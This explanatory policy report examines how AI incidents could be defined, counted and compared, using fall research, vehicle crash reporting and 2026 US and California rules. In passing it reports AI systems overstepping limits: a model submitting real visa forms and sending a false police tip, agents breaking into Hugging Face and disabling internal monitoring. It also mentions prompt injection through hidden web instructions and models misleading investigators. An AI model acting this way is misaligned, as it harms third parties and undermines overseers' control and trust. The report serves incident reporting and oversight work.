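AI developers' incident counts are hard to compare because people choose their own chatbots, and a company that sells to programmers will see different failures from one that sells to teenagers. Sidhu and colleagues also identify the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

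A single developer can come closer to a trial by randomly assigning users to an old or a new version of a model, monitoring both in the same way and comparing the incident rates. Even if its monitors missed most incidents, the ratio of the two rates would be accurate as long as they missed the same share for each version. They would miss a larger share for the new version if its mistakes were harder to notice. Such a test would help the developer decide whether to release the new version, but it would not show whether a competitor's model was safer.

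Comparing one developer's totals over time is riskier. If the developer improves its monitoring and detects 60% of its incidents instead of 30%, its count doubles even though its systems are no more dangerous.

### How many events go unrecorded

Counts made under the same definition can differ widely, even for something as visible as a fall. Hauer and colleagues give evidence that community health records capture fewer than 20% of the falls patients report. A town that asked its residents could therefore find more than five times as many falls as a town that relied on those records.

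Hauer and colleagues describe the extra falls reported in diaries as a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because somebody is studying them. They say it is unclear how much people with diaries over-report or under-report falls, so even diaries, the recommended method, may not give the true number.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure cited earlier, but only 13.7% of incidents in the company's other cloud services.

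Chen and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A monitor can detect a failed request more easily than a prompt but bad answer, and users often had to report bad answers themselves.

The study could not include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Most of the incidents it included were slow responses, failed deployments and similar faults, so its figures are weak evidence of how well companies detect harm to users, which may be harder to see.

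Monitors can also make a count too high. Chen and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for other services. The formula assumes that staff have removed false alarms, but a company that reported alerts without checking them would look worse than one that investigated each alert.

Some differences in detection have little to do with effort. A company that runs its own chatbot can see the conversations, while one that supplies a model to other businesses may see only part of what happens in their products. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of other applications. If harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and the deployer may both be unable to detect it and depend entirely on reports from those affected.

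Independent databases can't easily fill these gaps, because their totals depend on who publishes. The main analysis in the Agent Incident Registry covers 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Kumar and colleagues took 75 of them from one security research site, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes also appear more often in the registry. A ranking by number of records could therefore penalise the companies that disclose most, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to rank companies.

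A very large reporting system has the same limitation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report incidents confidentially. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for 2023. But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA has said the reports cannot show how often incidents happen or provide a stable trend.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says that some people don't know about the reporting system and that motivation to report differs considerably between parts of the industry. Some people may also file a report to reduce their blame for breaking a rule. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so the drop is little evidence that each flight became safer.

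The reports are still useful for finding hazards. In 2023, an alert about confusing markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted cross on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. The airport didn't need to know how many pilots had been confused. An AI reporting system could help find hazards in the same way, even if its totals were useless for comparing companies.

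### Choosing a measure of exposure

A complete count would still need a denominator. Falls researchers have used many, and Hauer and colleagues list rates per 100 person-years, per 100 patient-days and per 1,000 resident weeks, among others. These all measure a person's time at risk, so they are easy to convert. For example, 4 falls per 1,000 patient-days is about 1.5 falls per person-year.

AI developers could divide their incident counts by the number of users, sessions, agent-hours (the total time agents spend working) or actions. No fixed rule converts one into another, and the choice can change which company looks safer. In the invented example below, most of company C's customers use a chatbot, while most of company D's run agents.

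| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 40 | 60 |
| Users | 10 million | 5 million |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 6 million |
| All actions by agents | 100 million | 1,200 million |
| **Incidents per million users** | **4** | **12** |
| **Incidents per million agent-hours** | **20** | **10** |
| **Incidents per 100 million actions** | **40** | **5** |

Company D has three times the incident rate per user but an eighth of the rate per action. Both comparisons are correct. The rate per user matters more to someone asking how many customers are affected, and the rate per action matters more to a business deciding which agent to trust with a task.

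Agent-hours and actions have weaknesses that person-years do not. If a new agent does the same work in half the time, with the same number of incidents, its rate per hour doubles. If a developer redesigns an agent to take ten small steps instead of one large one, the agent's rate per action may drop by 90% without any gain in safety. Incidents per completed task might be a steadier measure, but only for tasks of similar length and difficulty.

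The denominator should also include only use in which the event could occur. Users who only chat can't experience an unauthorised action by an agent, so including them makes company C look safer than it is. Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of chatbots and self-harm by estimating the number of relevant conversations.

Developers mostly publish user counts, although OpenAI has also published the share of users whose conversations show certain signs of distress. No leading developer appears to publish regular totals of sessions, agent-hours or actions that outsiders could use to calculate its incident rate. Kumar and colleagues could not calculate failure rates for agents because public disclosures lack these totals.

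Chen and colleagues found that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the rise to the millions of people who began using the models. That is plausible, but they don't give the number of requests, and company policy kept them from publishing the number of incidents. Readers therefore can't tell whether each request became more or less likely to go wrong.

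### One crash definition for automated vehicles

US regulators have already given one group of AI developers a shared definition. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes. Its order covers automated driving systems (such as those in Waymo's robotaxis), which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention.

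NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as "any physical impact" between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved without touching anything if it allegedly contributed to someone else's crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the definition is meant to be broad and objective so that companies make fewer subjective judgements. ProFaNE had much the same aim when it defined a fall.

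NHTSA has kept this definition since 2021, but it raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies had to report even trivial damage in crashes that involved an automated driving system. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, they no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits an automated vehicle, causing less than $1,000 of damage and no other serious consequence.

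The table applies the two versions to some invented cases, all involving a car that was driving itself on a public road.

| What happened | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver bumps the stationary car, causing $600 of damage | Report | No report |
| Another driver hits the car, causing $3,000 of damage | Report | Monthly report |
| The car bumps a parked van, causing $600 of damage | Report | Monthly report |
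| The car knocks over a cyclist, who is bruised | Report | Report within five days |
| The car brakes hard and just misses a cyclist | No report | No report |

The first row shows that the definition of a crash is the same in both versions. A company's total could still drop in 2025 without any improvement in its driving, and the drop would be largest for companies whose cars are often hit while standing still. Researchers can track the trend by counting only crashes that both versions cover, such as those that set off an airbag.

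The new threshold also reintroduces some judgement, because a company has to decide whether damage can "reasonably" be expected to exceed $1,000. Damage from the same collision may cost more to repair on a car with expensive sensors in its bumper, so even with a threshold in dollars, one company may count a collision that another would not.

NHTSA was more cautious about changing the rule that companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It kept the 30-second period in 2026, partly because a significant change would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

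### Why companies' crash reports still differ

The order requires companies to report an alleged crash even if they have not verified it, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so the share reported should be high. But the duty begins only when a company hears about a crash, so the order does much less to raise the share detected.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that unequal access to crash data can distort comparisons. Some manufacturers receive detailed data from their vehicles almost immediately after a crash. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer with better data may report more crashes only because it knows about more of them, as developer A does in the example with a shared definition.

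Crash detection probably differs most between automated driving and Level 2 systems. Companies usually monitor their automated vehicles closely, while most vehicles with Level 2 systems belong to private owners. NHTSA expects about 2,810 reports a year of the more serious crashes involving automated driving and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The criteria are nearly the same, except that a crash in which a vehicle needs towing counts only for automated driving. Yet millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems, far more than have automated driving. These totals can't show which technology is safer, because detection and miles driven differ so much.

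The records have other flaws. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as automated driving, or the reverse. More than one company may report the same crash, and NHTSA can't always match the reports. Companies can also ask to keep their description of a crash confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how they classified the crash.

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far the vehicles travel. In 2026, several organisations asked for changes to the reporting requirements, but NHTSA declined to add total mileage or near misses. It said the order is an early warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of technologies. NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates a company.

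That is a reasonable position for a regulator looking for dangerous defects, because one report of a car that fails to detect cyclists may justify an investigation however many miles the company's cars have driven. But it means that five years of mandatory reporting under one definition still haven't given the public a fair way to rank companies.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo combines this figure with the crashes it reports to NHTSA and compares the resulting rate with that of human drivers in the same areas.

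| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Before dividing by miles, Waymo had to deal with a difference in definitions, because its own reports include very minor contact, while human crash data come mostly from the police. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all its reported crashes with police records would have made Waymo look much worse, so it concentrated on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which appear in both sets of data. It also left out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police records would not count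 that car as a crashed vehicle.

Waymo then raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach police records. If it did this by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate was about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo made no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably understate slightly how much lower its rates are.

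Finally, the risk per mile varies by place. The injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, after Waymo weights each rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. A robotaxi company that operated only in Phoenix could look safe against a national average because of where it drove. Waymo acknowledges that its weighting doesn't account for every difference. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the available mileage data for human drivers don't include the time of day.

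Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent analysis is important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but a higher rate in Austin.

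Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both findings may be correct, because the institute counted a broader class of crashes and its data ended in 2024, when Waymo had probably driven relatively few miles there. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and the list of crashes it used.

AI developers would find much of this hard to copy. The comparison with human drivers works because police record injury crashes whoever is driving, and researchers have estimated how many the police miss. The closest AI equivalent is a break-in by an AI agent, which the victim may notice independently of the developer, as Hugging Face did. Harmful advice from a chatbot has no equivalent of a police report, and there is no unit of chatbot use equivalent to a mile driven.

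Even for cars, the method compares one company with human drivers, not with its competitors. To compare two robotaxi companies, researchers would need both companies' mileage by area and some assurance that both detect injuries equally well.

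## Who could set a shared definition, and why would developers use it?

In October 2026, three US agencies published a usable definition of incidents involving AI agents, so the harder problem is getting developers to apply it honestly. Fall researchers benefit from sharing a definition, but an AI company that reports more incidents may mainly help the people suing it.

Copsey and colleagues say researchers benefit when trials measure the same things, because reviewers can combine the results more effectively. Results from a small trial can then help answer a question that the trial was too small to settle alone. A high number of falls doesn't embarrass the research team, because the trial's result depends on the difference between two groups. Most of the teams also had no product to protect. Of the 34 trials Copsey and colleagues examined, 24 had only non-industry funding and two had only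 industry funding.

When a developer counts incidents, it is reporting on its own product. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Openness can also bring bad press. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

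A company that cared only about its own costs would report an incident when

*p* × *D* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that outsiders would discover a concealed incident, *D* is what the discovery would cost the company, and *R* is the cost of reporting. To use invented figures, if reporting costs $10 million and discovery costs $50 million, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already announced the attack, so discovery was likely. When an agent disables monitoring inside its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to notice. OpenAI disclosed such behaviour anyway, so companies weigh more than these three quantities.

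Protection from penalties lowers *R*, and outside auditors raise *p*. A shared definition has a smaller effect. It makes it harder for a company to say it honestly didn't think an event counted, which may raise *D*.

### The federal steps of autumn 2026

President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in late September and signed a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic incident prompted the task force's first action. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and that the department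 processed none of them.

The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that it adopted a charter giving it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

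A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents. *Key Practices* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

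This definition is close to the draft definition discussed earlier, which counted any action that takes effect outside the operator's limits. Like the ProFaNE definition, it does not require harm. It also has a separate term, "SI control near-miss", for an occurrence that was not an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Two words in the definition give companies room to exclude events. The first is "uninstructed". If a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful to engineers, who would fix instructed and uninstructed behavior differently. But someone has to find out why the agent acted before counting the event, as with definitions of a fall that exclude falls caused by seizures. A company that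 wanted a lower count could blame outside instructions in doubtful cases.

"Significant" is a bigger problem because it brings severity back into the definition. One company might dismiss 20 incomplete visa forms as trivial, while another might report them because the model reached a live government system. It would be better to count every completed action outside the operator's limits and use a separate severity scale to decide which ones to report. The agencies say that control incidents range in severity, but they list severity scores as future work and meanwhile advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. Two developers could therefore follow the practices and still produce counts that aren't comparable.

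A shared severity scale would need testing too. When Gomez and colleagues scored ten AI incidents, mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots reached only level 3 of 5 in any one category of harm, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine scores across categories.

### Keeping the definition current

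The federal agencies anticipated the common objection that AI changes too fast for a fixed definition. They labelled their practices "Ver 1.0" and expect new technical methods to keep changing the details.

Version numbers help only if somebody measures the effect of each change. Suppose a developer counts 40 incidents in 2027 under version 1 and 66 in 2028 under version 2, an apparent rise of 65%. If its staff also apply version 1 to the 2028 records and find 44 incidents, the rise under a constant definition is 10%, and the rest comes from the new wording. Applying both versions for a year takes staff time, but it lets the developer compare counts from before and after the change.

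Revising the definition often would still be a mistake. If it covers only what happened, and not which technologies or harms matter most, whoever maintains it can update the severity scale and the reporting form often while keeping the definition unchanged for years.

### Possible authors

| Possible author | What it had done by December 2026 | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Published a definition in 2024 and a reporting framework in 2025 | Works across many countries | Its "incident" requires harm, and it cannot make companies report |
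| Standards bodies | NIST was planning to update its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents | Used to writing and revising technical wording | Companies can usually ignore a voluntary standard |
| State and EU regulators | Wrote definitions into law | Can fine companies | Amending a law is slow, and their definitions differ |
| US task force | Chose an official to build a reporting system | Has the leading developers' signatures on an accord | The accord is nonbinding |
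| Industry group | Its members agreed to share some information about threats | Members can see incidents that outsiders cannot | Members would be defining their own failures |
| Research network | Nobody appears to have formed one for this purpose | Could test wording without a stake in the totals | Has no access to companies' logs |

The OECD's reach would be valuable, but the OECD would have to add a term for harmless control failures, because its "hazard" category also covers unsafe conditions.

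Formal standards are further behind. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that no standards exist for AI incidents, and that efforts at transparency will be unreliable without them. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to do, including clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Unless those responsibilities are clear, a definition that relies on an "operator" may leave two companies each assuming that the other is counting incidents.

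NIST's independence is also in doubt. The NIST centre that helped write the October practices is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Foreign regulators may hesitate to adopt wording that the White House could change for political reasons, even if the definition itself is sound.

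The industry has its own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers that has published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which members share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model that submits a real visa form instead of a practice one does not clearly belong to any of these categories. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the federal task force, may also let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards.

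Many advocacy groups oppose letting companies write the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding government standards. They argued that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Their objection is strongest for reporting thresholds and penalties, where companies have an obvious interest in leniency. Companies' engineers still need to help word the definition, because they know what can be learned from the logs.

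A research network could run the coding test described earlier, which nobody appears to have done for a general definition. Regulators and NIST could then adopt the wording that passed. The network would need members from many countries and professions, since Copsey and colleagues conclude that ProFaNE might have had more influence with a broader group and a better plan for spreading its advice. It would also need a developer willing to share logs. Otherwise, the coders would have to test the definition on news reports.

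### OpenAI's request to amend California's law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development to stop models getting around internal controls.

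OpenAI proposes defining an incident as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement on the current law, which mostly applies only after harm has occurred. But the rest of the wording fits the Hugging Face breach so closely that it leaves out many other kinds of incident. The table compares the proposal with the federal definition, using an invented example for the last case.

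| What happened | Federal "SI control incident" | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents reportedly take over a German website | Yes, if the reports are right | Only if it could have exposed confidential information |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa forms | Probably | No |
| Anthropic's model sends the police a false tip | Probably | No |
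| OpenAI's agents disable monitoring inside the company | Yes | No, because no third party is involved |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent under test break into a company's private files | Not as the primary cause | Yes |

California could adopt OpenAI's wording as one item on a list of events that always require a report. If it were the whole definition, it would miss most of the control failures that companies disclosed in 2026.

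OpenAI's motives are mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who thinks large companies could absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says its own safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its request for regulation may also reassure regulators and investors after the breach. These motives are a reason for someone else to draft the wording, but not a reason to reject covering models in training, which other groups with no such stake support.

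### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations in September for the reporting rules in US states and the EU. Only the first two would change which events companies must report.

| Recommendation | What it would mainly affect |
|---|---|
| 1. Include near misses | What counts |
| 2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | What counts |
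| 3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Accuracy of reports |
| 4. Make it easier to attribute agents | Detection |
| 5. Specify which data developers must preserve | Detection and accuracy |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Willingness to report |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Prevention |

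Attribution means working out which system an agent belongs to and who runs it. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim could contact the operator at once, and the two companies would be less likely to record the same event as separate incidents.

One objection to the first recommendation is that reports would overwhelm the office that receives them. Suppose 20 developers each send 50 near misses a month, and an official needs four hours to read each one properly. The office would need about 25 full-time staff to do 4,000 hours of reading a month. If developers instead sent monthly totals, as suggested earlier, and full reports on only the most informative 5%, the work would drop to 200 hours, a little more than one person's job.

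Some events should skip this filter. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of an "always notify" list from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report every case of smallpox. Their list for AI covers help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised copying of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They argue that an event should be reported before it causes harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risk and its consequences.

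### California's implementation and the case for a wider net

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026; lead author Scott Singer) largely accepts SB 53 as it stands and discusses how to make it work. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma: lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

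On this view, incident reports are valuable mainly because policymakers can learn from them, so a narrow definition defeats the purpose even if it is fair to companies. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see how incoming reports are sorted as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years.

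Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. One now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier AI well enough to draft these rules. The report discloses them, and anyone who convenes a group to define incidents should also publish its members' interests.

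Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab, think that rules for frontier developers miss much of the risk. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it. But researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang would rather judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

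They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) cannot see how it is used on other people's computers. The federal definition would suit this approach, since every agent has an operator, even when its developer can't see how it is used. Enforcing such broad reporting would be much harder, because six large developers can staff a reporting team, but a shop owner whose agent orders the wrong stock probably won't fill in a government form. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. For small operators, a voluntary channel with a very short form seems more realistic than a legal duty.

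### Safe harbours and independent investigation

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one in 2024 for developers that feared reports would increase their legal exposure. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Staying silent would then cost developers money even when nobody could prove that a particular incident had happened, but someone would have to judge what good faith means.

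The federal task force moved towards this idea at a private meeting on 12 November. Its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report serious security incidents, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Ketan, 2026). A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies that failed to report. The meeting discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites Reuters. So it is unclear how far the protection would extend to developers whose own models cause an incident.

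This was advice to agencies, and a developer could not yet rely on it in court. Federal agencies also cannot promise that a state attorney general or an injured customer won't sue.

The main danger of a safe harbour is that a company could gain immunity for carelessness by reporting an incident. A narrower version would reduce penalties only for companies that report within a few days of detecting an incident and preserve their logs. Victims would still be free to sue over the harm. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how many more reports such protection would produce.

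Independent investigators could check whether those reports are accurate. International aviation rules, which Gomez and colleagues cite, require investigations of near misses without assigning blame. EU rules on AI do not require an outside investigation, and the voluntary one at OpenAI covered only dates that the company chose. Investigators also need preserved logs because they can't rely on the model's account of what happened. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for achieving results, have incentives to mislead investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this.

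OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could examine a random sample of the events that a company decided not to count. Provided the auditor picks the sample, this would be one of the best defences against companies interpreting the definition to exclude events they don't want to count.

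### How outside reviewers could appraise developers' reports

Reviewers of fall trials publicly rate how well each trial recorded falls, which gives researchers a reason to follow common methods. Outside reviewers could similarly rate AI incident reports and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests.

Future of Life Institute already assesses companies on incident reporting, partly through a survey. OpenAI's answer was that it had developed incident response programmes and was continuing to improve them. A reader can't tell from this how many incidents OpenAI found or what it counted as one. With a shared definition, reviewers could ask narrower questions:

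| Question | What a good report would contain |
|---|---|
| Which definition did the developer use? | Its name and version, with any changes to the wording |
| Which systems does the count cover? | Separate figures for training, testing, internal use and customers |
| What counts as one incident? | A rule for repeated actions and groups of agents |
| How did staff find incidents? | Sources of detection, and results from planted test events |
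| How long did each step take? | Dates when the incident began, when staff detected it and when they notified others |
| Did the developer separate near misses and severity? | A total for each, graded on a published scale |
| How much use does the count reflect? | Agent-hours, completed tasks or another relevant measure |
| Which doubtful events did staff exclude? | The number, the reasons and an outside check of a sample |

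Two reviewers should answer each question independently and bring in a third to settle disagreements, as Hauer and colleagues did when reviewing fall trials. They should mark an answer "unclear" when a document doesn't address the question, because the developer may have done the work without reporting it. They can then ask the developer and publish its reply.

Suppose a system card reports 12 control incidents during testing and a competitor's reports 30, and both cite version 1.0 of the federal definition. The first gives no information about detection or exposure, while the second says its monitors caught 80% of planted test events. Reviewers should rate the second report as more reliable, but they should not compare the totals or conclude that the first model is safer.

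Developers who publish no count should get the worst rating; otherwise, publishing nothing would be the safest strategy. Ratings will influence companies only if somebody acts on them. Hoefer suggests that insurers could use incident records to learn which controls reduce risk. If an insurer charged less for well-documented reporting, or a large customer required it, developers would get a benefit similar to the one fall researchers get when their trials are pooled.
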